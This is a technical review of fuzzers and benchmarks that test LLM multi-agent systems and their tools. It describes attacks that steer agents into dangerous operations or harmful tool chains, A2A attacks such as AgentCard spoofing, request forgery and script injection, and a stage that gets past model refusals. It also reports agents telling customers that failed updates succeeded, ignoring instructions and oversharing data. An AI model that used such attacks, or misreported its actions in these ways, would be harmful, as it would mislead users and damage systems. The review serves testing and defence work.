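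The same run can thus count as complete coverage or as half. With a fixed order, coverage cannot rise after one good run. The number of paths can grow quickly when agents converse freely. If five agents worked independently from the script instead of two, there would be 120 legal paths, and one run would cover less than 1% of them. FLARE cuts off paths at the application's maximum number of turns, so their number stays finite, whereas A2A's interruption loop allows infinitely many sequences.

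If the order of steps in a recorded conversation doesn't match one of these paths exactly, FLARE merges consecutive turns, folds in nested tool calls, reorders independent steps, and tries again. A language model does the matching. The reordering rule could inflate measured coverage. The two paths in the table differ only in the order of two independent steps, so the rule, if applied freely, would let a single run count for both.

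Intra-agent coverage concerns what each agent does in its own turns. The model divides each agent's job into separate behaviours, such as making the video and ending the workflow. It then adds three kinds of anomaly: an agent that produces no valid output for three turns in a row, a loop that continues after the work is done, and an agent that drifts outside its role. If *B* is the whole list:

intra-agent coverage = (behaviours in *B* that occurred in some run) / (all behaviours in *B*)

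After each run, a model reads the full log and decides which listed behaviours occurred. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) instead checks coverage mechanically from the trace.

Including the anomalies makes the percentage hard to interpret, because an application can reach 100% only by misbehaving in every listed way. In the paper's example run of ShortsMaker, FLARE had observed every expected behaviour but had not observed two of the anomalies. Steering a fuzzer towards anomalies makes some sense, but a score that rises when the application fails does not measure how thoroughly the tests exercise it.

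Neither measure would distinguish between the two outcomes of the flight booking, because the agents speak in the same order in both and the list would probably describe each as booking a flight.

### How two agents judge a run

FLARE gives its judges a shortened log. It contains the order in which agents spoke, a record of each tool call, a flag for whether the run timed out or looped, and excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of what each agent wrote. The judges have much less to read this way, but the excerpts could leave out the sentence where an agent made its mistake.

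One agent compares this log with the specification and reports violations of four types:

- **Task execution:** an agent produces the wrong output, exceeds its role or refuses its task.
- **Tool invocation:** an agent uses a tool in a way that the specification doesn't allow, or with unsuitable arguments.
- **Agent relationships:** agents speak in an order that breaks the rules or their dependencies.
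- **System termination:** the application stops too early or carries on after it should have stopped.

A second agent checks each report for mistakes and omissions. The two agents exchange messages until they agree or reach a round limit. They work from the same log and specification, so an error in either source can mislead both agents.

### Sixteen applications

Hui and colleagues took the 15 most-starred AutoGen applications in a GitHub search and added one official example. The programs are small, with 80 to 550 lines of code, and nine come from two repositories. Their tasks include writing reports, analysing data and playing chess. The researchers acknowledge that such programs may not reflect the complexity of industrial systems.

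They compared FLARE with three other fuzzers. PythonFuzz alters inputs byte by byte, and Frelatage generates structured data for Python programs. LLM-Fuzzer, originally a tool for getting language models to ignore their safety rules, varies the wording of the user's request. The table gives averages over the applications, with the best of the three for each measure:

| Coverage | FLARE | Best other fuzzer |
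|---|---|---|
| Statements | 94.2% | about 87% |
| Branches | 81.7% | about 77% |
| Inter-agent | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Intra-agent | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Intra-agent, without anomalies | 100% | 100% |

The abstract gives 91.1% for FLARE's intra-agent coverage, but the 16 individual scores average 91.4%.

FLARE's clearest advantage is in inter-agent coverage. About six points of its 9.5-point lead come from one application, a chess simulation in which FLARE covered the legal path and none of the others did.

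FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer achieved nearly equal intra-agent coverage. FLARE scored higher on eight applications, LLM-Fuzzer on five, and they tied on three. Both covered every expected behaviour in all 16 applications, so the remaining difference is in how many anomalies they provoked. Even PythonFuzz, which does not take language into account, covered every expected behaviour in 14. Hui and colleagues explain that most agents have one simple job, which an ordinary run is enough to exercise.

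The individual scores also raise a doubt about the comparison. For an application that writes financial reports, the four fuzzers scored 95%, 86.7%, 92.3% and 94.1%. The simplest matching fractions are 19/20, 13/15, 12/13 and 16/17, and no single list of 100 or fewer behaviours could produce all four scores. Unless the scores are averages of several runs, FLARE's model seems to have drawn up a new list for each fuzzer, in which case a gap of 1.3 points means very little.

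### The 56 failures

FLARE reported 61 failures, of which five were crashes and 56 were failures in how the agents behaved. It found at least one behavioral failure in 14 of the 16 applications.

| Type | Failures | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | 25 | Ignored instructions (15), missing response (4), malformed output (2), repeated work (2), wrong role (1), refusal (1) |
| Tool invocation | 16 | Error while the tool ran (7), tool not called (5), call that didn't fit the tool's specification (4) |
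| System termination | 11 | Round limit reached (6), stopping condition violated (5) |
| Agent relationships | 4 | Wrong speaking order (4) |
| Crash | 5 | |

These counts come from the paper's tables, where the figures for each application add up to the same totals. The introduction reports 61 multi-agent failures and 5 crashes, apparently counting the crashes twice. The discussion of termination failures also differs from the table, listing only ten: six violated conditions and four round limits.

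In one of the 15 cases of ignored instructions, an agent prompted to analyse property listings in Rome processed data for Milan instead. FLARE could catch this semantic failure because the city was in the prompt.

In one of the tool failures, an agent wrote a script that needed a nonexistent software package. The script failed, the agent responsible for running it crashed, and the application had no fallback. Detecting this failure wouldn't have required a language model, and the same is probably true of others. Ordinary code could check for tool errors, malformed output, arguments that don't fit the schema, exceeded round limits and, at least where the order is fixed, agents speaking out of turn. Those causes account for 23 of the 56 failures.

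### Better search or a better oracle?

Hui and colleagues count 56 multi-agent failures for FLARE and none for the other fuzzers, but the others could not detect such failures because they report only crashes and uncaught exceptions. If LLM-Fuzzer had sent an agent to Milan instead of Rome, it would have recorded a successful run.

| Fuzzer | Crashes | Failures according to the judging agents |
|---|---|---|
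| FLARE | 5 | 56 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 6 | Not measured |
| Frelatage | 4 | Not measured |
| PythonFuzz | 2 | Not measured |

The crash column is the only one in which all four fuzzers use the same oracle, and FLARE has no advantage there. Hui and colleagues attribute LLM-Fuzzer's lead to a single crash, in which its attack text overflowed the model's context. But their table shows a larger difference. Together, the other fuzzers crashed five applications in which FLARE recorded no crash, and FLARE crashed only one that they didn't.

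Finding some of the failures also seems to require no search. The setting that makes ShortsMaker loop should affect any run in which the director finishes a video, whatever the temperature or model. The same goes for a round limit too low for the task. An observer with FLARE's specification might have found both failures by running the unmodified program once.

FLARE probably searches better than the two conventional fuzzers, whose random changes often stop the agents from interacting at all. LLM-Fuzzer is a stronger baseline because it sends requests the models can process, and it reached almost the same intra-agent coverage as FLARE.

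Two further experiments would separate the effect of the fuzzing from that of the judges. One would apply FLARE's judges to the logs from LLM-Fuzzer, as far as the specification still covered the altered requests. The other would apply them to logs from the unmodified application, run as many times as FLARE ran its variants. If the judges found 50 failures in these repeated runs, the fuzzing would have contributed very little. Hui and colleagues report neither experiment. Long and colleagues included a control of this kind when they applied LogicHunter's judge to failures from rival test generators.

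The study doesn't isolate the effect of coverage guidance from the rest of the search either. Every expected behaviour was covered and most applications reached 100% path coverage, so a run could often increase coverage only by provoking a new anomaly. FLARE might have done equally well by choosing its variants at random.

### Did anyone confirm the failures?

Hui and colleagues checked the specifications by hand, but the only review of the 56 failures they describe is the one by FLARE's second agent. They don't mention reporting any of the failures to the applications' developers. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats checking the oracle as part of the testing problem. FLARE's false-alarm rate is unknown, while ToFu's was about a fifth, even with direct evidence for many of its candidates.

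Multi-agent runs are harder to judge than calls to a tool. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable responses. An agent may skip a tool because it ignored an instruction or because it already had the information it needed. FLARE counts five failures of this type, and a developer might well dispute some of them.

A repeat of the experiment shows how far the results depend on the judge. Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model behind FLARE and left the rest of the method unchanged:

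| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct parts of specifications | 61 of 64 | 63 of 64 |
| Statement coverage | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Intra-agent coverage | 91.4% | 81.6% |
| Multi-agent failures | 56 | 67 |
| Crashes | 5 | 5 |

The text gives different coverage figures for Gemini, 83.75% between agents and 94.71% within them, which don't match the table under either reading.

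The researchers conclude that FLARE is robust to the choice of model. This holds for statement coverage and the number of crashes, which conventional code can measure and which hardly changed. But among the results that depend on a model's judgement, failures rose by 20% and intra-agent coverage fell by ten points. Hui and colleagues credit Gemini's stronger reasoning for the extra failures. They may be right, but a judge that raised more false alarms would produce the same increase. They don't report how many of the 56 failures reappeared among the 67, which would help distinguish these explanations.

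Even a real failure may result from FLARE's settings rather than a flaw in the application. FLARE changes temperatures and swaps models, and the study doesn't report how many failures occurred with the developer's own settings. If an agent ignores its instructions only at a temperature nobody would use, its developer has little to fix. Swapping models is easier to justify, because providers update their models anyway.

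FLARE's prompts also partly overlap with its test set. They contain worked examples from three of the 16 tested applications, including ShortsMaker. The example that shows the first judging agent how to recognise a violated speaking order comes from an application that resolves business problems. That application has the most reported failures, eight of the 56, and one of them is a violated speaking order. Excluding it would still leave 48 failures, so the overlap matters less than the missing review.

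### Failure types in an earlier taxonomy

FLARE's categories follow from the four parts of its specification, so it can only report failures that fit them. A classification that researchers built from recorded runs gives some idea of what those categories leave out. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published one in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, together with more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They developed it by studying 150 traces closely with expert annotators, and arrived at 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

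| Group in the taxonomy | Examples | Closest types in FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not recognising when to stop | Task execution, system termination |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | Agent relationships, in part |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all | System termination, in part |

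The two schemes agree most closely on individual agents that ignore instructions or don't stop at the right time. FLARE covers tools in more detail than the taxonomy, which has no separate group for them.

FLARE and the taxonomy differ most on communication. FLARE's relationship category covers only the order in which agents speak, and it contains four failures. In the taxonomy, misalignment is mainly about what agents tell each other. Two agents can speak in the right order while one omits information the other needs. FLARE has no rule that checks for this directly, though it might report a failed task if the specification lists the missing information as a required output. Its count of four is therefore poor evidence that communication failures are rare.

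The travel agency's agent in the flight example should have asked which date the traveller meant, and failing to ask is one of the failures that Cemri and colleagues list. FLARE would report this only if the agent's prompt told it to ask about ambiguous dates, and a developer who had thought to include that instruction would probably have prevented most of the wrong bookings already.

A failure may also belong to several categories at once. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy that covers only communication, allows multiple labels per failure because causes can interact, whereas FLARE's tables give each failure one type and one cause. If the agent that analysed Milan had received the wrong city from another agent, a developer who saw only a label for ignored instructions would look for the fault in the wrong prompt.

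## Testing tools through the agent that calls them

ToFu can call a booking tool with any arguments, but a traveller can only write a request. The model then selects which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments. Several research groups therefore test tools the way users reach them, by writing a request, running the agent and observing what the tools do.

Testing a tool through an agent is harder because the tester no longer controls the calls. AFLNet returns a server to a chosen state by resending the same opening messages. With an agent, the tester has to find a request that leads the model to make the calls that reach that state, then check how often it does, because the same request can produce different calls on different runs.

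### ToolFuzz and incomplete documentation

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for tools whose documentation misleads the model. Milev and colleagues ran American Fuzzy Lop, a conventional fuzzer, on one agent tool for several hours, and it never produced an input that resembled realistic use. ToolFuzz instead uses a language model to write its requests, and looks for two kinds of failure.

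The first kind is a runtime error. ToolFuzz calls the tool directly with many generated arguments and collects those that make it fail. A model turns each one into a plausible user request, and ToolFuzz checks whether the request leads the agent to trigger an error. In one example, a map tool rejects any search of 100 characters or more, but its documentation doesn't mention the limit, so a request with several long addresses fails. Here the error does indicate a fault, because the agent had no way of knowing about the limit.

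For runtime errors, ToolFuzz's main advantage is that it needs fewer requests. On 32 public tools and 33 that the researchers built for the evaluation, it found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. A model that wrote test requests from the documentation alone found 38 with 28,824 requests, and one that also read the source code found 42 with 20,440.

The second kind is a wrong answer with no error. A model writes a template such as "Find [venue] in [city]" and fills the blanks with synonyms, on the principle that requests with the same meaning should get the same result. ToolFuzz reports a failure only if three checks all fail:

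1. The agent calls the tool with identical arguments each time.
2. The tool returns identical results.
3. The agent's answer resembles an expected answer, which a model produces by majority vote.

In the map example, the agent searched for grocery shops near San Jose using four wordings. One returned ten results and the other three returned none. Another failure involved PubMed, a database of medical papers. A request for papers from 2020 returned one from 2024 because the documentation left out the syntax for searching by date. After the researchers added it, the same request returned a paper from 2020.

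ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests in this way. The researchers checked them by hand and found 622 real failures and 534 false alarms:

false discovery rate = 534 / (534 + 622) = 46%

The two simpler methods were far worse, with 11 real failures among 124 reports and 15 among 178. Still, a developer using ToolFuzz would spend nearly half the time on false reports. The first two checks are probably too easy to fail. "San Jose" and "San Jose, USA" are different strings with the same meaning, and live search results can change between runs. In such cases the result depends on the third check, where a model may have to guess the answer to a question about current data.

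The true reports do contain useful information. When the researchers gave the failed requests to a model and asked it to improve the documentation of a terminal tool, the agent's success rate on a set of file tasks rose from 22% to 30%. Rewriting the documentation without those examples raised it to 25% at best.

Comparing synonyms could also expose the traveller's misread date. If ToolFuzz treated "4 March 2027" and "03/04/2027" as equivalent, the agent would send different arguments for the two and the first check would fail. This would work only if the model that writes the synonyms parsed the date month first. If it parsed the date day first, it would pair "03/04/2027" with "3 April 2027", and the wrong booking would pass the check.

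### Aiming at a dangerous operation

ToolFuzz starts from a tool's documentation, while AgentFuzz (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, 2025) starts from operations in the agent's source code that could do damage, such as running code or querying a database. AgentFuzz is a directed fuzzer, which means it tries to reach chosen points in the program instead of any code it hasn't run before.

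AgentFuzz traces the functions that lead to each operation. A model guesses from their names what sort of request would use them, and writes a first request. AgentFuzz runs it, scores the result and keeps revising whichever request scores highest:

score = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is a model's 0-to-10 rating of how well the functions that ran match the target's purpose. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the remaining distance to the operation in the program's control flow. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same target route.

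Although *S* and *D* have equal weights, *D* can't exceed 1 before a run reaches the operation, so *S* dominates the score. The study's tests of individual components are consistent with this. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents. Without *S* it found 27, hardly more than the 26 it found when it picked requests at random. It found 25 with the first requests alone, so most of its success comes from a model that writes a good first request, and feedback accounts for the other nine.

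Manual review confirmed all 34, and Liu and colleagues report 23 identifiers in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities. They also reviewed 83 of the 828 dangerous operations that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real vulnerability. The agent stored text from one message, and that text reached the dangerous operation only when the user sent a second message. AgentFuzz could not have found this because it sends a single request per test. If the sample is representative, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities, though an estimate from one case is very rough.

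*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to MCP servers but splits the feedback into two scores. One measures whether the agent chose the right tool, and the other measures how far the argument got towards the dangerous operation. If the agent chose the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewords the task. If the agent chose the right tool but the argument didn't get through, VIPER-MCP changes only the argument. This avoids breaking the part of a request that already works. In a test on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities, VIPER-MCP triggered a vulnerability on 120, but on only 86 when it used a single kind of revision for both problems.

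In a scan of 39,884 server projects, VIPER-MCP found 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which have CVE identifiers. Its reported miss rate of 7.7% (10 of 130 vulnerable servers) favors the tool, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the vulnerabilities on 67 of those servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that their tool doesn't look for, so all ten were presumably among the other 63 servers. That would make the miss rate 16% on servers whose vulnerabilities other people had found. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 servers that experts judged safe, but in Ananto and colleagues' comparison it counted a script-running tool as vulnerable for running a script.

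Sun and colleagues also observed that agents often rewrite an unusual argument into a more ordinary one before sending it. A fault that ToFu can trigger directly may therefore be reachable through one agent but not another. If a test through an agent finds no faults, that result applies only to the model used in the test.

### ChainFuzzer and sequences of tools

SCAN-MCP predicted harmful sequences of tools from source code, but people had to run them by hand. *ChainFuzzer* (March 2026) predicts such sequences and then gets an agent to carry them out.

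It first scans the source code for tools whose inputs can reach one of five kinds of dangerous operation. It then works backwards from each of these tools to find others that could supply the input. It links two tools if one returns something that fits the other's parameters, or if one stores a file or database record that the other can read. These rules produce many sequences of tools that make no sense as a task, so a language model removes the implausible ones. The researchers checked 200 of the remaining sequences by hand and judged every link correct in 183.

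For each sequence, ChainFuzzer then needs a request that makes the agent follow it. A model writes a first attempt, and ChainFuzzer compares the trace of the run with the intended sequence. If they differ, a model identifies the cause. For example, an earlier step may not have created something that a later step needs, or the agent may have carried over the wrong value, stopped to ask for confirmation or chosen a different tool. Another model call then edits only the part of the request that caused the problem.

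Suppose a tester wants the travel agency's agent to search for a flight, book it and email the itinerary. The revisions might go like this:

| Request | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| "Email me the itinerary for a flight to New York." | The agent asks for a booking reference, since no booking exists |
| "Find a flight to New York, book it and email me the itinerary." | The agent books a flight but gives the email tool the flight number |
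| The same, with "Use the reference from the booking confirmation." | All three tools run in order, with the right reference |

ChainFuzzer accepts a request once it has worked five times in a row. On the 200 sequences that the researchers had checked, revision made a large difference:

| Measure | First request | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that followed the intended sequence | 27.05% | 95.45% |
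| Requests that worked five times in a row | 9.5% | 92.5% |

The sequences average 3.7 links, or nearly five tools. If every step were equally likely to succeed and independent of the others, the first row would mean that the agent took the right step about 76% of the time before revision and 99% after it. But the first requests varied a lot. If each had worked in 27% of runs, only about one in 700 would have succeeded five times in a row. The actual figure was 9.5%, which suggests that a few requests worked almost every time and most hardly ever did.

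### How to read the 365 vulnerabilities

The full experiment covered 20 popular agent applications with 998 tools, 199 of which can reach a dangerous operation. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 sequences and found a stable request for 2,213 of them. It reports 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these needed several tools. The total fell to 96 when ChainFuzzer did not revise requests, and to 132 without the stage that handles test inputs the model refuses.

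Those 365 vulnerabilities end in at most 199 tools, so the study must count some tools more than once, for separate operations or for separate routes to the same operation. A developer might be able to fix several of these vulnerabilities with one change. Differences in counting may explain part of the gap between ChainFuzzer's 365 and AgentFuzz's 34, since 13 of the 20 applications appear in both studies. The two studies also used different models.

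ChainFuzzer's definition of a vulnerability is also broad. For tools that run commands, it counts any case where text from the test input influences the command. VIPER-MCP's rules exclude tools whose purpose is to run commands, but *ChainFuzzer* mentions no such exclusion. In 225 of the 365 cases, the hostile text came from the user's own request, which matters less when the agent runs on that user's computer. *ChainFuzzer* doesn't report whether any developer has confirmed the findings.

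ChainFuzzer's results without sequence extraction are stronger evidence that sequences matter than its total number of vulnerabilities. Without extraction, it found 63 vulnerabilities but none from two of the five kinds, which seem to have depended on earlier calls.

ChainFuzzer made 236,000 tool calls in 68 hours, or about one a second, far fewer than ToFu manages without a model.

### A replacement for the recorded prefix

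A stable request serves the same purpose as AFLNet's prefix, bringing the system to a chosen state often enough to make testing there meaningful. Extracting sequences first also keeps the search small, with about 119 sequences per application out of the 5.6 million chains of two to four tools that an average agent in the study allows. Seven months later, Ananto and colleagues still describe choosing useful sequences across large tool collections as an open problem.

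A second study supports steering. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also generates requests from a graph of tools, but it looks for agents that share too much data. For example, an agent asked to email an auditor the date of a payment may send the whole record, including the card number. On test agents built from common tools, 150 targeted requests reached 98.68% of the sequences known to have this problem, while unguided requests reached less than 20% after 300 attempts. On five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, targeted requests triggered 2,337 of 2,370 intended paths, and the agents shared too much on 759 of them. The study shares two authors with ChainFuzzer, so it is not fully independent.

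ChainFuzzer's first requests already specify step by step which tools the agent should use, and the revisions make them more explicit. This is reasonable for testing what a determined attacker could do, but high reachability in such a test is weak evidence that ordinary users would often trigger the same sequence by accident.

In their tests of ten multi-agent workflows, Kahani and Bagherzadeh set a stricter condition that a request may not name the tool or agent it is meant to reach. In one workflow, a general assistant should pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent. Three requests for help in Spanish failed because the assistant answered them itself. The handoff took place on the fourth, which included a request to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish. With up to five attempts each, the method reached 54 of 75 links between agents and their tools (72%) and 36 of 48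 handoffs (75%), though elsewhere the researchers count only 65 links and 41 handoffs. These rates are well below ChainFuzzer's 92.5%. The natural wording may be one reason, but the agents also ran on a smaller model, and the researchers measured each workflow only once.

### What steering leaves out

When the agent does something unexpected, ChainFuzzer treats it as a mistake in the request and edits the request until the agent stops doing it. AFLNet would instead explore from the unexpected state. If the travel agent sometimes books before it has searched, ChainFuzzer would reword the request, even though a tester might want to know about the behaviour. FLARE, by contrast, favours seeds that produce a new order of speakers.

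The choice of targets also excludes most tools. About 800 of the 998 tools in the ChainFuzzer study have no dangerous operation that their inputs can reach, so ChainFuzzer runs them only as steps toward a tool that does. Counting the tools that ran would not reveal this. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the tests call, and points out that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. The flight-booking tool would probably not be a target. Even if it were, booking the wrong date involves no dangerous operation, so none of the oracles in AgentFuzz, VIPER-MCP or ChainFuzzer would detect the error.

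Researchers can target other harms, as Lin and colleagues did with excessive sharing. AgentDoS, the fuzzer in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, steers agents towards exhausting resources and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. But in each case, someone had to define the harm before the search began.

These methods also steer the agent with a single opening request. An A2A task can stop to ask for information, and the tester would then need to word the answer to steer the agent too. Delegation weakens the tester's control further, because the model behind the traveller's assistant writes the message that the travel agency's agent receives, and it may leave out the phrase that made the tester's request work.

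## Injecting faults into the messages agents read

A tester who can't control what one agent writes to another can still alter the message in transit. This is a form of fault injection, which means introducing a known error into a running system and observing the effects. The test driver intercepts a well-formed message, replaces something true with something false, and passes the result to a real model. The tester knows exactly what changed and can test how the model handles the message, whereas a mocked reply tests the harness without a model.

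Knowing what changed isn't always enough to identify a failure. Suppose the traveller's assistant asks for a flight on 4 March, the test driver changes the date to 5 March, and the agency's agent books a flight for 5 March. The booking is wrong, but the agent followed the message it received. The test reveals a weakness in the agent only if it could see other information that contradicted the altered date.

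### Four faults with known contradictions

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark around this condition. They used τ-bench, an existing benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and added four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the agent reads | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | A return flight that is too early | The outbound flight, in the same message |
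| Payment source | The wrong category of payment | The payment identifier, in the same message |
| Item option | The wrong option for an ordered item | The shop's product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
| Suppressed update | A report that a change succeeded | The unchanged reservation, if the agent looks it up |

The benchmark has 30 cases of each kind. For each case, the researchers first confirmed that ordinary tool calls could reveal the contradiction before the agent needed the false fact. They went through 84 item-option candidates to find 30 that met this requirement.

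The study tested five agent configurations, each with a different model. A configuration faced a fault only if it had already solved the same task without one. This produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. The main analysis uses the first run of each case.

The return-date fault produced the clearest failures. In all 149 runs, agents accepted a return date that conflicted with the outbound flight in the same message. They accepted the payment fault in 89 of 150 runs.

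### An airline update that never happened

In the suppressed-update cases, a customer asks the airline's agent to change a reservation. The agent calls the update tool. The test driver blocks the change but returns `status: success`, so the stored reservation still has the old flight. Two runs could then continue like this:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool reports success | The tool reports success |
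| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent looks up the reservation and sees the old flight |
| 3 | The agent looks up the reservation and sees the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

The customer receives the same false statement in both runs. In run A, the agent trusted a tool that reported success, which was incautious but understandable. In run B, the agent ignored evidence it had already seen. A test that counts only accepted faults would score the two runs the same.

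He et al. therefore record two moments in each run: *T*ᴇ, when the agent has seen enough evidence to refute the false report, and *T*ₛ, when it first uses the fact in question. A run can show that the agent accepted the false report despite contrary evidence only if *T*ᴇ < *T*ₛ.

In the suppressed-update runs, agents accepted the false report 101 times out of 141. In 44 of those 101 runs, the agent eventually saw the unchanged reservation, 17 times before first use and 27 times afterwards. A tester who ignored the timing would report 44 cases of an agent disregarding evidence instead of 17.

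The study's figures also show what happened in the runs where agents rejected the report:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Accepted the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| After first use | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The overall acceptance rate of 72% therefore depends mostly on how often agents checked. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked it up in its 30 runs and accepted the report every time. He and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as causal, because an agent that checks may also be more careful in other ways.

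Checking also depended on the interface. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back in a paired test of 115 runs, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero, and the number that accepted the false report rose from 76 to 115. A low score in such a test may therefore reflect the tool's interface as much as the model.

Seeing the evidence late still had some value. By the end of the run, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence after first use had stopped endorsing the false report, while 14 of the 17 that saw it before first use still endorsed the report. A late correction may not undo the harm, because the customer could already have acted on the false statement.

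### Finding these events automatically

Human reviewers labelled 120 of the faulted runs, and He and colleagues used these labels to test several automatic analysers. An analyser had to decide whether the agent accepted the fault and find the step where it first relied on it. The F1 scores below cover the first task:

| Analyser | F1 for acceptance | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the trace | 0.64 | 34% |
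| Language model also told what would contradict the fault | 0.82 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, adapted for this test | 0.82 | 51% |
| Rules derived from correct database states | 0.77 | 0% |

The analysers often recognised that a run contained a fault but wrongly concluded that the agent had accepted it. Among runs where the agent had not accepted the fault, the better-informed language model made this mistake in 16 of the 20 it judged, and AgentRx made it in 16 of 30. AgentRx found at least 90% of the acceptances where contrary evidence appeared at some point, but only 9% where none appeared.

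The benchmark's labelling procedure applies a written definition for each fault. It agreed with the reviewers on acceptance in 111 of the 120 runs. Knowing what changed seems to help testers most when they have also defined what counts as relying on the change.

### Attacks through A2A messages

SSCBench uses accidental faults in tool results. A2ABreak looked for deliberate attacks on A2A, but only in the specification. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested a running system made from the official A2A sample code. It has a host agent that passes requests to three remote agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance, and tried six classes of attack:

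| Category | Attack class | Success rate | Success rate with NVIDIA's guardrail software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | AgentCard spoofing | about 82% | Not tested |
| Supply chain | Capability cloaking | 100% | Not tested |
| Protocol logic | Cycle overflow | 100% | 66–73% |
| Protocol logic | Half-open task flooding | 100% | 85–91% |
| Protocol logic | Agent-side request forgery | 100% | 23–48% |
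| Protocol logic | Artifact-triggered script injection | 100% | 91–94% |

The oracles for the four protocol-logic classes need little judgement because they check for a timeout, repeated routing or a marker string in a reply. However, a marker may show only that dangerous content was delivered. For example, the script injection test counts a success when the marked content reaches the client agent, whether or not a browser runs it.

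The spoofing score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. In each trial, the agent chooses among one genuine Agent Card and several fakes. With ten fakes, a random choice would be wrong about nine times in ten, so an 82% success rate for the attack is slightly better for the defender than guessing. The study also varied the number of fakes:

| Fakes | Attack success | Expected from random guessing |
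|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Most of the increase would therefore occur even if agents chose at random. This is still a security problem, because agents that can't tell a genuine card from a fake need protocol safeguards such as verified signatures.

Li and colleagues present the results as evidence that current A2A deployments lack robust safeguards. The attacks worked on the sample code, but the study didn't test any commercial deployments, where companies may add their own protections.

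### From a local exploit to a changed outcome

A2ASecBench mostly measures whether an attack takes effect at its point of entry, but another agent may still catch it before it affects the user's task. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) follows attacks through longer tasks to measure how often this happens.

In one finance task, a coordinating agent needs the approval status of a batch of payments. A participant misdescribes its service to get the coordinator to choose it as the source. If the coordinator does, the attack has succeeded locally. The payments agent might then trust the status and prepare the batch for submission, or check the approval records and put the batch on hold.

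The benchmark has 975 pairs of tasks. The two versions of a pair differ only in one property that the malicious participant controls. The pairs cover five areas of business and three protocols: A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). They also cover five classes of risk, concerning identity, capabilities, routing, the authority of content and the validity of reused objects. Liu and colleagues ran every pair with three models and calculated two rates:

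local success = (completed pairs where the attack took effect) / (all completed pairs)

consequence rate = (pairs where it also changed the task's outcome) / (completed pairs where it took effect)

Local success was often 90% or more, while the consequence rate ranged from 7.1% to 100%. The table gives the range across the three models for some of the results:

| Protocol and risk | Local success | Consequence rate |
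|---|---|---|
| A2A, average of all classes | 98–100% | 83–86% |
| ANP, authority of content | 89–97% | 7–19% |
| BCS, routing | 48–67% | 100% |

The ANP attacks succeeded locally more often than the BCS attacks but changed the outcome less often, in roughly 7–18% of completed pairs compared with 48–67%. Liu and colleagues suggest that later agents often reinterpret content or ask for evidence before acting on it, whereas a corrupted route sends the task down a path with few further checks.

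Smaller differences are less reliable. The A2A part has 325 pairs, so one incomplete pair would lower the completion rate for its risk class by more than 0.3 percentage points. Yet the study reports rates of 99.8% and 99.9% for several A2A classes, which is impossible if each pair ran once per model, as the stated number of runs implies. The model that ran the agents also judged ambiguous outcomes, so a difference between models could come from the judging as well as the agents.

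On the finance tasks, the study also tested a defence that checks whether a message has the authority for its proposed use. Average local success fell from 86% to 54% and the consequence rate from 66% to 31%, while task completion fell from 99.8% to 95.1%.

### Fixed and generated test cases

All three benchmarks use test cases prepared before the agents run. A2ASecBench comes closest to generating them, using a language model to combine a description of an attack class with a scenario. It has 1,500 attack tasks and 300 harmless ones. For SSCBench, the researchers applied four templates to existing records and selected 120 of the 602 resulting candidates.

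MCP-Injector chooses its faults while the agent is running. To make them realistic, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classified 57,240 discussions from MCP projects and drew faults at random according to how often each kind appeared. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were delays or missing replies. In 450 runs with injected faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of two related models did not keep a larger share of its original score than the smaller one, although the study couldn't rule out a modest difference.

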